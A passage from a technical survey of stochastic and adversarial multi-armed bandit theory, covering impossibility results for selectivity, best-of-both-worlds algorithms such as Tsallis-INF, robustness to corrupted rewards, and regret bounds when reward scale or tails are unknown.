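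Under CROP, playing informative arms can still cause losses in a short run. Jun and Zhang cite an experiment by Hao and colleagues on linear bandits, in which an asymptotically optimal algorithm did worse than an optimistic one until about round 2,000. Jun and Zhang describe a policy for the cheating-code class that achieves the better of the two regrets, up to constants, at every horizon. They leave open whether this is possible for every finite class while keeping the optimal long-run rate.

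## Whether one algorithm can match the best of several specialised ones (2011 to 2021)

In 2011, Salomon and colleagues asked whether, given one policy that suits easy environments and another that suits hard ones, a third can do as well as the better of the two in every environment. They called this ability selectivity and proved that it is impossible in general if Θ includes every list of distributions that each take two values in [0, 1]. The journal version is *Lower Bounds and Selectivity of Weak-Consistent Policies in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (2013). Jun and Zhang's policy later combined the strengths of two others for the cheating-code class.

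Several later algorithms nevertheless come close to the best possible regret in two very different settings at once. The results are compatible because they concern different classes of environments and use different measures of success.

### Exploring less than UCB1

UCB(ρ) is Salomon and Audibert's UCB1(ρ), with ρ log t in the bonus. Suppose there are two arms whose rewards are fixed numbers, Δ apart. One play of each shows which is better, so a policy that explores little has an advantage. The better arm's index is always above its reward, so UCB(ρ) plays the worse arm in round t only if that arm's bonus is at least Δ. This requires T_2, the number of times the worse arm has already been played, to be at most (ρ log t)/Δ², so the regret is at most (ρ/Δ) log n + Δ. For a gap of 3/4 and a million rounds, UCB(0.2) plays the worse arm at most 5 times, while the same argument gives a limit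 of 50 for UCB1.

For ρ below 1/2, this saving can cause high regret in harder environments. Salomon and colleagues consider a fair coin that pays 1 or 0, and a second arm that always pays 1/2 − Δ, slightly less than the coin's expected payoff. Suppose that after (ρ log n)/Δ tosses, the coin's observed average is below 1/2 by more than Δ + √Δ. The coin's bonus is at most √Δ for the rest of the run, so its index stays below 1/2 − Δ and the policy never tosses it again. When Δ is small, this happens with probability about n^(−2ρ) and causes regret of about Δn. The expected regret can therefore be of order n^(1−2ρ), up to an arbitrarily small change in the exponent, and they proved a matching upper bound.

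(The preprint's proof estimates this probability with a normal approximation, whose error is of order 1/√(log n) and far larger than the probability itself. The exact formula for coin tosses gives the same exponent, so the result stands.)

The exponent 1 − 2ρ applies only as the gap approaches zero. With ρ = 0.2, the exponent in that limit is 0.6, but for a gap of 0.1 the same argument gives a loss of only about 0.1 · n^0.19, which is less than 4 at n = 10⁸. This helps explain why small values of ρ did so well in Salomon and Audibert's simulations.

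### Why no policy matches both

Take any consistent policy, and UCB(ρ) with ρ below 0.4. Salomon and colleagues proved that for every policy A there is an environment in which the ratio

E_θ[R_n(A)] / min( E_θ[R_n(consistent policy)], E_θ[R_n(UCB(ρ))] )

keeps returning to values above some number greater than 1, however large n becomes.

The proof is by contradiction. If A matches the consistent policy in every environment, then A is also consistent, and the lower bound of Burnetas and Katehakis applies to it. Suppose arm 1 always pays 0 and arm 2 always pays 3/4. A must rule out the possibility that arm 1 pays 1 with probability slightly above 3/4 and has paid only 0 so far by chance. Each observed 0 is about four times as likely if arm 1 always pays 0 as under this alternative, so A needs at least about (log n)/log 4, or 0.72 log n, plays of arm 1. UCB(ρ) plays arm 1 only about 1.78ρ log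 n times, which is fewer than A needs if ρ is below 0.4. A therefore cannot match UCB(ρ) in this environment.

UCB(ρ) does better here because it does not guard against the unlucky arm. If arm 1 has returned only zeros, those rewards are not enough to tell whether the environment is the easy one or the hard one, and finding out requires the plays that UCB(ρ) avoids. Salomon and colleagues point out that the difficulty would disappear if one could observe all the rewards from both policies, because it would then be enough to pool them and choose the arm with the highest average.

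The theorem concerns constant factors in the regret, and with ρ = 0.2 it implies that a consistent policy has at least about twice the regret of UCB(ρ) in the example. It doesn't rule out a policy whose long-run regret stays within a factor of three of each specialist's. Whether such a policy exists depends on how far the specialist for easy environments departs from consistency.

### Weaker requirements than consistency

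Salomon and colleagues call a policy α-consistent if its expected regret grows more slowly than n^a for every a > α, in every environment of the class. Ordinary consistency is the case α = 0, and UCB(ρ) is (1 − 2ρ)-consistent for ρ below 1/2. They proved that every α-consistent policy satisfies

lim inf E_θ[T_k(n)] / log n ≥ (1 − α) / KL_inf(ν_k, μ∗)

for every inferior arm k whose KL_inf is positive and finite.

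The change-of-measure proof for consistent policies needs only one change: in the environment where arm k is best, the policy may now play the other arms about n^α times on average. The probability that it almost never plays arm k can therefore be as high as n^(α−1), instead of close to 1/n. The policy then needs only (1 − α) log n evidence against this environment, instead of log n. UCB(ρ) on fixed rewards shows that the dependence on 1 − α is correct up to a constant.

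This bound also limits the advantage of UCB(ρ) over the best consistent policies. In the long run, the regret of UCB(ρ) is at least 2ρ times the lower bound for consistent policies. Where these bounds apply, a consistent policy that attains its lower bound therefore has at most 1/(2ρ) times the regret of UCB(ρ), or 2.5 times for ρ = 0.2.

No such factor exists if the only requirement is that regret divided by n tends to zero in every environment, a condition called Hannan consistency. Replacing ρ log t by log log t in the bonus gives a policy that meets this condition. Its regret on fixed rewards is at most (log log n)/Δ + Δ, so a logarithmic lower bound no longer holds in every environment. In hard environments its regret bound is very weak, slightly above n/log n. To match both this policy and a consistent one, even up to a constant factor, a single policy would have to play the worse arm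 at least order log n times and at most order log log n times. These requirements conflict, so selectivity fails by a factor that grows without limit.

Salomon and colleagues proved that no policy has regret that grows more slowly than log n in every environment. In the two-environment example, a policy whose regret grows more slowly than log n in the low environment has regret of at least order √n in the high one.

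### Smaller worst-case regret for a favourite arm

A designer may want to favour an arm instead of a type of environment. Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, gives the example of a company that tries new strategies but wants especially small regret if its existing strategy turns out to be nearly optimal. The benchmark is a worst case over environments for each arm separately. Let B_i be a bound on the expected regret relative to arm i that holds for all mean rewards within 1 of each other, with normal noise of variance 1. Lattimore proved that, up to constant factors, a policy can achieve the bounds B_1, ..., B_K exactly when

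B_i ≥ min( n, Σ_{j≠i} n/B_j ) for every arm i.

With two arms, this means B_1 times B_2 must be at least n, where B_1 and B_2 are the worst-case regrets relative to each arm. For 10,000 rounds, and leaving out constants, a policy can have a worst-case regret of 100 relative to each arm, or 10 relative to one and 1,000 relative to the other. If the regret relative to one arm stays bounded for all n, the worst-case regret relative to every other arm is proportional to n.

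The proof compares two environments. In the first, the favourite, arm 1, is slightly better than arm k, and in the second the order is reversed. The difference in means is of order B_k/n, just large enough that in the second environment the policy must play arm k most of the time to keep its regret below B_k. Telling the two environments apart takes about (n/B_k)² plays of arm k. In the first environment, each of these plays adds about B_k/n to the regret relative to arm 1, for a total of about n/B_k. Summing over all arms other than arm 1 gives the condition.

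Lattimore cites earlier work showing that if the player sees the rewards of all arms after every round, it can keep its regret relative to one favoured arm constant with little increase in its regret relative to the others. In a bandit problem, the player sees only the reward of the arm it plays, so testing another arm means not playing the favourite in that round.

Lattimore's trade-off concerns gaps that shrink as n grows, whereas Salomon and colleagues fix the environment and let n go to infinity. With fixed gaps, an algorithm can favour an arm without increasing the order of its regret. A version of UCB that gives arms different bonuses has worst-case regret within a factor of √(log n) of the chosen B_i. In any fixed environment, its regret is also of order Σ (log n)/Δ_k for large enough n, like that of UCB1, unless one of the B_i is almost as large as n.

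A similar bound on the product of two regrets applies when an algorithm favours a class of environments. *Causal Bandits* (2024) studies a player who observes an additional variable after each choice. In "benign" environments, the choice affects the reward only through this variable, so a player who knows this can pool data from different arms. Up to logarithmic factors, the worst-case regret over benign environments times the worst-case regret over all environments must be at least Kn. With K = 100 arms, n = 10,000 rounds and a variable with four values, an algorithm specialised for benign environments could achieve a worst-case regret of about 200 on them, and one designed for all environments could achieve about 1,000 overall. An algorithm that achieves 200 on benign environments must have a worst-case regret of at least about 5,000 over all environments.

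### Random rewards and adversarial rewards

In an adversarial bandit problem, an opponent may choose any rewards and may change which arm is better during the run. Regret is measured against the single arm that does best over all n rounds. *The best of both worlds* (Bubeck and Slivkins, 2012) compares two specialised algorithms. UCB1 has logarithmic regret when rewards are random but can have regret proportional to n against an opponent. Exp3, which chooses arms at random with probabilities that depend on past rewards, has regret of order √n against an opponent, up to factors involving K. In its original form, it also has regret of this order when rewards are random.

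They asked whether one algorithm could come close to both without knowing which setting it is in. Their answer was SAO, which works roughly as follows for two arms.

1. Choose between the arms by a fair coin until one looks clearly better.
2. Play that arm from then on, but go back to the other in round t with probability τ/(2t), where τ is the length of the first phase.
3. After each round, check whether the estimates are still consistent with fixed distributions. If they are not, switch for good to a version of Exp3.

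One check compares each arm's ordinary average with a weighted estimate, in which the algorithm divides every observed reward by its probability of choosing that arm. Both estimate the same mean if the rewards are random, but they can differ if an opponent changes the rewards over time. These checks limit how much an opponent can gain undetected, even though the algorithm rarely plays the arm that appears worse.

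The expected regret of SAO is of order (K/Δ)(log n)² log K for random rewards and √(nK) (log n)^(3/2) log K against an opponent. In *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, Auer and Chiang (2016) asked whether the factor (log n)² could become log n. It can if adversarial regret is measured against the arm with the highest average total over many runs, but not if it is measured against the arm that turns out best in each run and the opponent can react to the player's choices.

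Their impossibility proof begins with one arm whose reward is always 1/2 and another whose reward is 1 with probability 3/8. They divide the run into on the order of log n phases, each three times as long as the one before. If the player tests the second arm only (log n)^β times in total, with β below 2, some phase contains at most about (log n)^(β−1) tests. The opponent raises the second arm's mean to 5/8 at the start of that phase. With so few tests, the player fails to notice the change with probability at least n^(−ε), for any ε > 0 and large enough n, and the loss can be close to order n.

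A player who notices the change can do better than either arm by playing the first arm before it and the second afterwards, which makes the player's regret negative. When the benchmark is the same arm in every run, these gains can offset the rare large losses. A reactive opponent prevents these gains by lowering the second arm's mean again as soon as the player has tested it often enough. For any chosen a below 1, the player's expected regret then exceeds n^a once n is large enough.

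### How Tsallis-INF works

Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, found a much simpler algorithm that achieves the optimal order for both kinds of rewards under the benchmark of an arm fixed across runs. It has no tests and no switch, and it does not need to know n. It works with losses, which here are 1 minus the reward. After playing arm i, it divides the observed loss by the probability of having chosen i and adds the result to L_i, its estimate of the arm's total loss. In round t it then plays arm i with probability

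w_i = 4 / ( η_t (L_i − x) )², with η_t = 2/√t,

where x is the number below all the L_i for which the probabilities add up to 1.

For random rewards, the estimated total loss of an inferior arm exceeds the best arm's by about Δ_i t after t rounds. Putting this into the formula shows that the algorithm plays the inferior arm with probability roughly 1/(Δ_i² t). Summing over n rounds gives (log n)/Δ_i² plays of that arm and a regret of (log n)/Δ_i, which is the right order. With two arms, a gap of 1/4 and estimates equal to their expected values, the algorithm plays the worse arm with probability about 0.08 in round 100 and 0.0015 in round 10,000.

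This calculation is only a guide, because the estimates L_i are very noisy. The proof avoids them. The general analysis for adversarial rewards bounds the regret by a constant times the sum of √(w_i/t) over the inferior arms and all rounds, leaving aside smaller terms. For random rewards, the regret also equals the sum of Δ_i w_i. Writing R = 2R − R, one can use the upper bound for 2R and the exact formula for the R subtracted from it. Each arm then contributes at most

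2c√(w_i/t) − Δ_i w_i ≤ c²/(Δ_i t)

in round t, whatever the value of w_i, and the sum over t is again of order (log n)/Δ_i.

The regret of this version is at most 4√(Kn) + 1 against any opponent. For random rewards with a single best arm, it is at most

Σ (4 log n + 12)/Δ_i + 4 log n + 1/Δ + √K + 8,

where the sum is over the inferior arms. For two arms, a gap of 1/4 and 10,000 rounds, the bounds are about 567 and 246. UCB1's bound for the same random rewards is 296, so the protection against an opponent does not even worsen the guarantee here. Another version with less noisy estimates comes within a factor of two of the Lai–Robbins bound when all means are close to 1/2. The proof needs the best arm to be unique, although Zimmert and Seldin's experiments suggested that the algorithm does not.

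The Tsallis-INF result does not contradict the impossibility of selectivity, because the algorithm matches only the order of two worst-case guarantees, whereas Salomon and colleagues require a policy to match another policy's leading constant in every environment. The result is also consistent with Auer and Chiang's limit, because Zimmert and Seldin do not compare the algorithm with the best arm of each run.

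### When someone corrupts part of the rewards

Some cases fall between random and adversarial rewards. In click fraud, for example, most visitors behave normally, but some clicks come from programs meant to mislead the algorithm. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, model such cases by letting an adversary alter the random rewards. The total corruption C is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change made to any arm's reward in that round. The class of environments grows with C, which the algorithm does not know.

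Algorithms such as UCB1 are vulnerable to corrupted rewards because they base most of their decisions on a small number of early observations. Corrupting about log n rounds can be enough to make the best arm look bad. The algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues runs several learners, or layers, and randomly picks one in each round. Layers that it picks often learn fast, while those it picks rarely learn slowly but encounter little of the corruption. If the total corruption is C, a layer that plays in one round out of C encounters about one unit of it on average. When a slow layer rules out an arm, all faster layers drop it as well.

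Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replaced the layers with a single algorithm, BARBAR. It works in epochs of increasing length and plays each arm about λ/(estimated gap)² times per epoch, estimating the gaps from the previous epoch only. It never drops an arm permanently, so the best arm can recover from early corruption. However, λ is very large. With two arms, 10,000 rounds and a 1% failure probability, it is about 10,200, so the first epoch would be longer than the whole run.

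The bounds on average regret, leaving out constant factors, are as follows. S stands for Σ (log n)/Δ_i.

| Algorithm | Regret measured in | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Layered elimination | corrupted rewards | Σ (KC + log n)/Δ_i · log(Kn) |
| BARBAR | uncorrupted means | KC + Σ (log(Kn))²/Δ_i |
| Tsallis-INF | corrupted rewards | S + √(SC) |

The two-environment example shows why the second column matters. Suppose the high environment is true, but for the first M rounds an adversary changes enough of arm 1's ones to zeros to imitate the low environment. The total corruption C is then about M/2. Any policy with logarithmic regret in the low environment plays arm 2 in almost all of these rounds. Measured in uncorrupted means, it loses about M/4, or C/2, so it cannot avoid regret proportional to C. Measured in corrupted rewards, it gains about M/4 relative to arm 1, because arm 2 was the better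 arm during those rounds.

Lykouris and colleagues proved that a linear dependence on C is necessary, even for corrupted rewards, in the following sense. If an algorithm has average regret of order (log n)/Δ without corruption, then for every constant ε > 0 there is an instance with corruption of order n^ε in which its regret is of order n^ε with constant probability. The √C bound for Tsallis-INF is compatible with this because it bounds average regret, and runs with negative regret can offset runs with high regret, as in Auer and Chiang's argument.

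Measuring regret with the uncorrupted means instead of the corrupted rewards changes it by at most 2C. Tsallis-INF's average regret under this measure is therefore of order S + C, without the factor K in BARBAR's bound. However, BARBAR's guarantee also holds with high probability and does not require a unique best arm.

*Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) extends the corruption model to click feedback on ranked lists, such as search results, where a user reads from the top and clicks on the first attractive item.

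### Choosing among nested classes of rules

In a contextual bandit problem, the player sees some information, called the context, before each choice, such as a visitor's age and location. The benchmark is the best fixed rule in some class, where a rule assigns an arm to every possible context. The Exp4 algorithm has regret of order √(Kn log N) for a class of N rules. A larger class is more likely to contain a good rule but has a weaker guarantee. Ideally, given a sequence of classes that each contain the one before, a single algorithm would match the regret guarantee for the smallest class that contains the best rule.

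Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, settled an open problem from 2020 by proving that one algorithm cannot, in general, match the best of several specialised ones. Suppose a small class contains only a baseline rule and a large class contains N rules. If an algorithm's regret relative to the baseline is at most c√n in every environment, then its regret relative to the large class is at least of order ((log N)/c)√n in some environment, provided log N is at least of order c². A master algorithm that runs one copy of Exp4 for each class and chooses which copy plays in each round achieves this trade-off, up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the numbers of arms and classes.

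Suppose there are a million rounds and log N = 100. Leaving out constants, an algorithm that achieves a regret of 1,000 relative to the baseline can do no better than 100,000 relative to the large class, and one that achieves 10,000 relative to the large class can do no better than 10,000 relative to the baseline. No algorithm can achieve both 1,000 relative to the baseline and 10,000 relative to the large class, as one might hope.

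The construction resembles the two-environment example. The baseline always chooses arm 3, whose loss is always 1/2 − Δ/4 and reveals nothing about the other rules. Every other rule chooses between arms 1 and 2 in its own random-looking way. Either all of these rules lose 1/2 on average, or exactly one loses only (1 − Δ)/2. Playing arm 1 or 2 shows how every rule would have done in that round, but if no good rule exists, it loses Δ/4 more than the baseline on average.

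Finding the good rule among N takes about (log N)/Δ² such plays. Marinov and Zimmert proved that finding out whether a good rule exists takes the same order of plays, so the algorithm cannot first run a much shorter test to decide whether the large class is worth exploring. Their exact trade-off for random rewards applies to algorithms that pick a rule before looking at the context, as Exp4 does. Their result for all other algorithms is less precise but still rules out the guarantee asked for in the open problem.

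They found the same trade-off when the benchmark can change arms up to S times. An opponent who watches the player can start a new phase, with a new best arm, as soon as the player has explored enough to find the current one. A player with regret c√(Kn) relative to the best single arm must then have regret of order (S/c)√(Kn) relative to the best sequence with S changes, for S at least of order c². This holds even if the player learns of every change when it happens. If the changes do not depend on the player's choices and the rewards are otherwise random, an earlier algorithm by Auer, Gajane and Ortner achieves regret of about √(SKn) without being given S.

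## Rewards of unknown scale or with unknown tails (2013 to 2026)

UCB1's bonus is sized for rewards between 0 and 1. If a company measures its income in cents instead of euros, every reward becomes a hundred times larger while the bonus stays the same, and the policy explores far too little. Rewards such as investment returns or insurance losses may have no natural upper limit, and a few extreme outcomes can make up much of the average.

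Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, asked how little a designer can know about the size of the rewards and still get logarithmic regret. They assume that every arm's reward X satisfies

E|X|^(1+ε) ≤ u,

where the designer knows both the exponent ε, between 0 and 1, and the bound u. With ε = 1 the condition limits the average squared reward, and therefore the variance. With a smaller ε the variance may be infinite. Distributions like these are called heavy-tailed, because very large values are much more common than under a normal distribution.

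The ordinary average is a poor estimate for such rewards, since one huge value can move it a long way. If the designer knows only that the variance is at most 1, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that the average of s rewards is within 1/√(sδ) of the mean with probability at least 1 − δ. For normal rewards the distance is about √(2 log(1/δ)/s). When δ is one in a million, the Chebyshev distance is 1,000/√s and the normal distance is 5.3/√s. An index policy needs δ to shrink like a power of 1/t, so it would explore far too much with the Chebyshev interval.

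Bubeck and colleagues replace the average with a truncated mean, which counts the t-th reward from an arm as zero if its size exceeds (ut/log(1/δ))^(1/(1+ε)). With ε = 1, u = 1, 1,000 rewards and log(1/δ) = 10, the threshold ends at 10, and for simplicity we treat it as 10 throughout. The discarded rewards contribute at most 1/10 to the mean, because E|X| restricted to |X| > 10 is at most E X²/10. The remaining rewards are bounded, so by Bernstein's inequality their average is off by more than about 0.17 with probability at most δ. A higher threshold would discard less of the mean but add more noise. The chosen threshold balances these errors, and both shrink like √(log(1/δ)/s), as for normal rewards.

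Using this estimate with a matching bonus, Bubeck and colleagues get expected regret of at most

Σ ( 8 (4u/Δ_k)^(1/ε) log n + 5Δ_k ),

summed over the inferior arms. For u = 1 and a gap of 0.1, the main term is 320 log n when ε = 1 and 12,800 log n when ε = 1/2. They also proved that for some pairs of arms no consistent policy can do better than 0.4 log n/Δ^(1/ε), which is 4 log n and 40 log n here. The constants are loose, but the dependence on the gap is right. So finite variance is enough for regret of the usual order, and even infinite variance leaves it logarithmic.

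With truncation around zero, adding the same amount to every reward can change the policy's choices. The median of means avoids this problem. It divides the rewards into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages, so an extreme reward distorts only its own block's average. Computing this estimate does not require u or ε, but computing the bonus still does.

### Why an unknown scale rules out logarithmic regret

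Suppose the designer knows that a bound exists but not what it is. Ashutosh, Kagrecha and colleagues (2020), in *Bandit algorithms*, considered four classes in which each arm may have

- any bounded distribution,
- any sub-Gaussian distribution (tails no heavier than those of some normal distribution),
- any sub-exponential distribution (tails no heavier than those of some exponential distribution), or
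- any distribution with a finite moment of some order above 1.

They proved that if a policy is consistent over one of these classes, then in every environment of that class with at least one inferior arm,

E_θ[R_n] / log n → ∞.

This holds even in an environment where all rewards lie between 0 and 1, because the policy must also work in environments where they do not.

The proof makes a bad arm the best one by adding a jackpot, a very large reward with a very small probability. Suppose arm k never pays more than v. Let ν′_k be the distribution that follows ν_k with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise pays an amount drawn uniformly between v and some larger number v′. Every reward that ν_k can produce is then 1/(1 − γ) times as likely under ν_k as under ν′_k, so

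KL(ν_k, ν′_k) = −log(1 − γ).

This formula does not depend on the size of the jackpot. The mean of ν′_k is (1 − γ)μ_k + γ(v + v′)/2, which exceeds μ∗ if v′ is large enough. Since γ can be arbitrarily small, KL_inf is zero, and the lower bound of Burnetas and Katehakis exceeds every multiple of log n. If arm k's rewards have no upper limit, one can instead move a little probability from below a very high threshold to above it. The new distribution has the same shape as the old one on each side of the threshold, so it stays in the class.

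Moving a probability of 0.001 in an arm's reward distribution to a value near 1,000 raises the mean by about 1, at a KL divergence of about 0.001. A consistent policy needs about 1,000 log n plays to rule out this jackpot, which is 13,800 plays when n is a million. A one-in-a-million jackpot worth a million raises the mean just as much, but ruling it out takes about a million times log n plays, which is more than the whole run. No analysis of the data can avoid this, because after 1,000 plays of an arm with a one-in-a-thousand jackpot, there is still a 37% chance that the jackpot has not appeared.

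Lattimore (2017) had already stated the result for sub-Gaussian rewards in *A Scale Free Algorithm for Stochastic Bandits with Bounded Kurtosis*, omitting the proof as standard. Ashutosh and colleagues drew the practical conclusion that every algorithm with logarithmic regret is fragile. If an algorithm has logarithmic regret for rewards in [0, 1], its regret must grow like a power of n in some bounded environment, at least along some sequence of horizons.

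### Regret slightly above logarithmic

The loss in each fixed environment can nevertheless be small. Ashutosh and colleagues propose R-UCB, which plays the arm with the largest value of

(average reward of arm k so far) + √( f(t) log t / T_k ).

In UCB1, f(t) is the constant 2. Here f is any increasing function that grows without limit but more slowly than every power of t, such as log t. Whatever constant the true scale of the rewards calls for, f(t) will eventually be larger. For sub-Gaussian rewards the expected regret is then at most

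Σ ( 4 f(n) (log n)/Δ_k + 4Δ_k )

once n is large enough. Lattimore had sketched a similar policy in a remark, with the same warning about large hidden constants.

f(t) is large enough for the proof to start controlling the policy's errors when it exceeds 8σ², where σ is the sub-Gaussian parameter (the standard deviation, for normal rewards). This happens at the following rounds.

| σ | f(t) = log t | f(t) = (log t)² |
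|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,981 | 17 |
| 2 | 8 × 10¹³ | 287 |
| 3 | 2 × 10³¹ | 4,843 |
| 10 | about 10³⁴⁷ | 2 × 10¹² |

Before that round, the policy may wrongly abandon the best arm, and the proof allows for a loss of a full gap per round. A faster-growing f shortens the wait but raises the regret afterwards. The threshold of 8σ² comes from the proof, and the wait may be shorter in practice. In simulations with two normal arms (means 1.7 and 3.7, standard deviations 1 and 3), f(t) = (log t)^1.6 had lower regret than (log t)² even at short horizons, where the theory suggests it could do worse.

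A rough guess about the scale helps a lot. If the designer thinks σ is about 8, then f(t) = 512 + log t starts at the right level for that guess and still protects against a wrong guess. Ashutosh and colleagues tested this choice on two normal arms with means 0 and 1 and standard deviations 1 and 10. Regret was lower than with f(t) = log t, even though the guess was too low for the second arm.

Their version for heavy tails, R-UCB-G, ignores rewards larger than f(t) and uses the bonus 1/log f(t) + 16 f(t)(log t)/T_k. The first term allows for the part of the mean that truncation may have removed, and it does not shrink as the arm is played. The proof cannot limit plays of the bad arm until this term falls below half the gap. With f(t) = (log t)², that takes 16 rounds for a gap of 1, but for a gap of 0.1 the number of rounds has more than 9,500 digits. I would therefore not call this regret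 nearly logarithmic in practice.

*Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (Gupta, Sethi and Agrawal, 2026) compares later policies for unknown scales, including g-Forcing and EL-F, which the paper introduces. Both get close to logarithmic regret by forcing extra plays of every arm.

### Naming the best arm

The jackpot argument has harsher consequences when the aim is to stop and name the best arm. Glynn and Juneja (2018), in *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits*, first circulated in 2015, were motivated by simulation. An engineer can simulate several designs for a factory or a computer network, and wants to pick the one with the best average performance, with an error probability of at most δ.

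For any particular set of light-tailed designs, the chance of picking the wrong one falls exponentially with the number of simulations. It is tempting to estimate the rate of this fall from the data and stop after order log(1/δ) runs. Glynn and Juneja proved that no such procedure can keep its promise over a class in which small changes in KL divergence can raise any mean as far as one likes. All light-tailed distributions with no upper limit form such a class. Their lower bound on the expected number of samples from an inferior arm k is

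log(1/(2.4δ)) / KL(ν_k, ν′_k),

for every alternative ν′_k that would make the arm best by the required margin. With δ = 0.05 the numerator is 2.12. A divergence of 0.001 therefore requires 2,120 samples and a divergence of one in a million requires 2.1 million. As the divergence can be arbitrarily small, the expected number is infinite, in every environment of the class. Knowing that the best mean leads by at least some fixed amount does not help.

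R-UCB avoids this problem because its guarantee allows the waiting time to depend on the environment. A procedure that stops must keep its error probability below the same δ in every environment, and it has no way to determine how long it needs to wait. If the error probability only has to be below δ in the limit as δ tends to zero, a finite number of samples suffices for light-tailed rewards, but that number must grow faster than log(1/δ). When bounds on the moments are known, Glynn and Juneja recover order log(1/δ) samples by truncating the rewards.

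### Worst-case regret when the range is unknown

R-UCB's long waits suggest that its worst-case regret is poor. Hadiji and Stoltz (2020), in *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits*, showed that this is unavoidable. They consider rewards in an interval [m, M] that the policy is not told, and measure worst-case regret in units of the interval's length. A policy has worst-case rate Φ(n) if

E_θ[R_n] ≤ (M − m) Φ(n)

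for every m < M, every environment with rewards in [m, M] and every n. With a known range, UCB1 has a worst-case rate of order √(n log n) and logarithmic regret in each environment. With an unknown range, Hadiji and Stoltz proved that if Φ(n)/n tends to zero, then in every environment

lim inf E_θ[R_n] / (n/Φ(n)) ≥ (1/16) Σ Δ_k.

For an environment θ and an inferior arm k, the derivation constructs a second environment θ′ in which arm k gives a reward of μ_k + 2Δ_k/γ with probability γ, which depends on n, and otherwise draws its reward as in θ. Its mean is now μ_k + 2Δ_k, so it is the best arm by Δ_k. For small γ, the range of the rewards in θ′ is about 2Δ_k/γ, and the worst-case guarantee limits the regret there to about (2Δ_k/γ)Φ(n). Each play of another arm adds at least Δ_k to the regret, so the policy can play the other arms at most about 2Φ(n)/γ times.

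Now set γ = 8Φ(n)/n. The policy then plays arm k in at least about three quarters of the rounds in θ′, while the same guarantee limits arm k to a vanishing share of the rounds in θ. To behave so differently, the policy must distinguish the two environments. It can do so only by seeing a jackpot, which takes on the order of 1/γ plays of arm k. By the inequality of Garivier and colleagues, the policy must therefore play arm k at least 1/(2γ) = n/(16Φ(n)) times in θ, for large n. Multiplying by the gap and summing over the arms gives the theorem.

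A policy with a worst-case rate of √n must therefore have regret of order √n in every environment with an inferior arm, even the easiest. Conversely, a policy with regret close to log n in each environment, such as R-UCB, must have a worst-case rate almost proportional to n.

The constant 1/16 makes this lower bound small at ordinary horizons. For two arms with a gap of 1/4 and Φ(n) = √n, the bound is √n/64, which is about 16 for a million rounds. UCB1's upper bound with a known range of [0, 1] is 443. At 10¹² rounds, the lower bound is 15,600 and UCB1's upper bound is 885, so not knowing the range clearly increases regret.

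Hadiji and Stoltz also found a policy that attains the trade-off by adding forced exploration to AdaHedge, an algorithm that adjusts to an unknown range when the player can see every arm's reward. For a chosen α from 1/2 up to but not including 1, the policy has a worst-case rate of order n^α and regret of order n^(1−α) in each environment. Their lower bound relies only on M being unknown. Rare large losses cannot make the best arm look worse than the others in the way that rare large rewards can, and earlier work had achieved logarithmic regret for rewards with a known upper limit and no lower limit.

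### Unknown moment bounds

The same trade-off is steeper for heavy tails. Genalti and Metelli (2026), in *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, assume that E|X|^(1+ε) ≤ u with a known ε and an unknown u. They measure worst-case regret in units of u^(1/(1+ε)), which for ε = 1 is the root mean square reward. If Φ(n) is the worst-case rate in these units and Ψ(n) is the rate at which regret grows in each fixed environment, then for large n

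Ψ(n) ≥ c (n/Φ(n))^((1+ε)/ε),

where c > 0 depends only on ε. For ε = 1 the right side is c(n/Φ(n))², the square of what Hadiji and Stoltz found for an unknown range.

The square arises because the guarantee is in units of the root mean square rather than the range. A bad arm might always pay 0, or it might pay 2Δ/γ with probability γ and 0 otherwise. In the second environment, the range is 2Δ/γ but the root mean square is only 2Δ/√γ, so a guarantee in units of the root mean square is much more demanding than one in units of the range. To meet it, the policy has to find rarer large payoffs. Genalti and Metelli set √γ = 16Φ(n)/n, so the policy needs on the order of 1/γ = (n/(16Φ(n)))² plays.

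Regret in a fixed environment cannot grow faster than the worst-case rate. Together with the trade-off, this means that Φ(n) must be at least of order n^(2/3) for ε = 1. A rate of √n is therefore impossible when the variance is unknown, although it is still possible when only the range is unknown. At a million rounds, leaving out constants, √n is 1,000 and n^(2/3) is 10,000.

Genalti, Marsigli and colleagues (2023) had earlier proved a weaker form of this result in *(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits*. For ε = 1 and two possible bounds u < u′, any policy that must handle both has regret of at least order (u′/u)^(1/4) √n in one of the two environments, measured in units of that environment's scale. At a fixed horizon this penalty is finite, because no gap exceeds 2√u and the regret in these units is therefore at most 2n. The paper nevertheless concluded that the penalty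 is infinite, because u′/u has no limit. The bound makes sense only when n is large compared with u′/u, and the n^(2/3) rate applies when the ratio is unrestricted.

A crude policy, AdaR-ETC, attains the new trade-off. It plays the arms in rotation for a fixed number of rounds, estimates each arm's mean by the median of means, and plays the arm with the highest estimate from then on. For ε = 1, two arms and a million rounds, the rotation lasts 13,276 rounds. With a gap of 1/4 between the arms' means, the rotation adds about 1,660 to the regret, nearly four times UCB1's bound for a known range. The policy must know the number of rounds n in advance, and Genalti and Metelli leave an anytime version to future work.

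If ε is also unknown, one can run the policy with ε set to 1. Up to logarithmic factors, the exponents of n in its worst-case regret then compare with the best possible exponents as follows.

| True ε | u and ε known | Only ε known | Neither known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 1/10 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Genalti and Metelli proved that no policy that keeps the exponent 2/3 at ε = 1 can improve on the last column. A designer who expects heavier tails could tune the policy for a smaller ε and accept more regret when the variance is finite. As ε approaches 0, the exponent approaches 1, and no policy has worst-case regret that grows more slowly than n uniformly over all ε.

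### Knowledge that rules out hidden jackpots

All of these lower bounds rely on one kind of alternative environment, in which an arm has high rewards that have not appeared yet. Logarithmic regret is achievable again when the designer knows enough to rule out such environments, even if the scale of the rewards is unknown.

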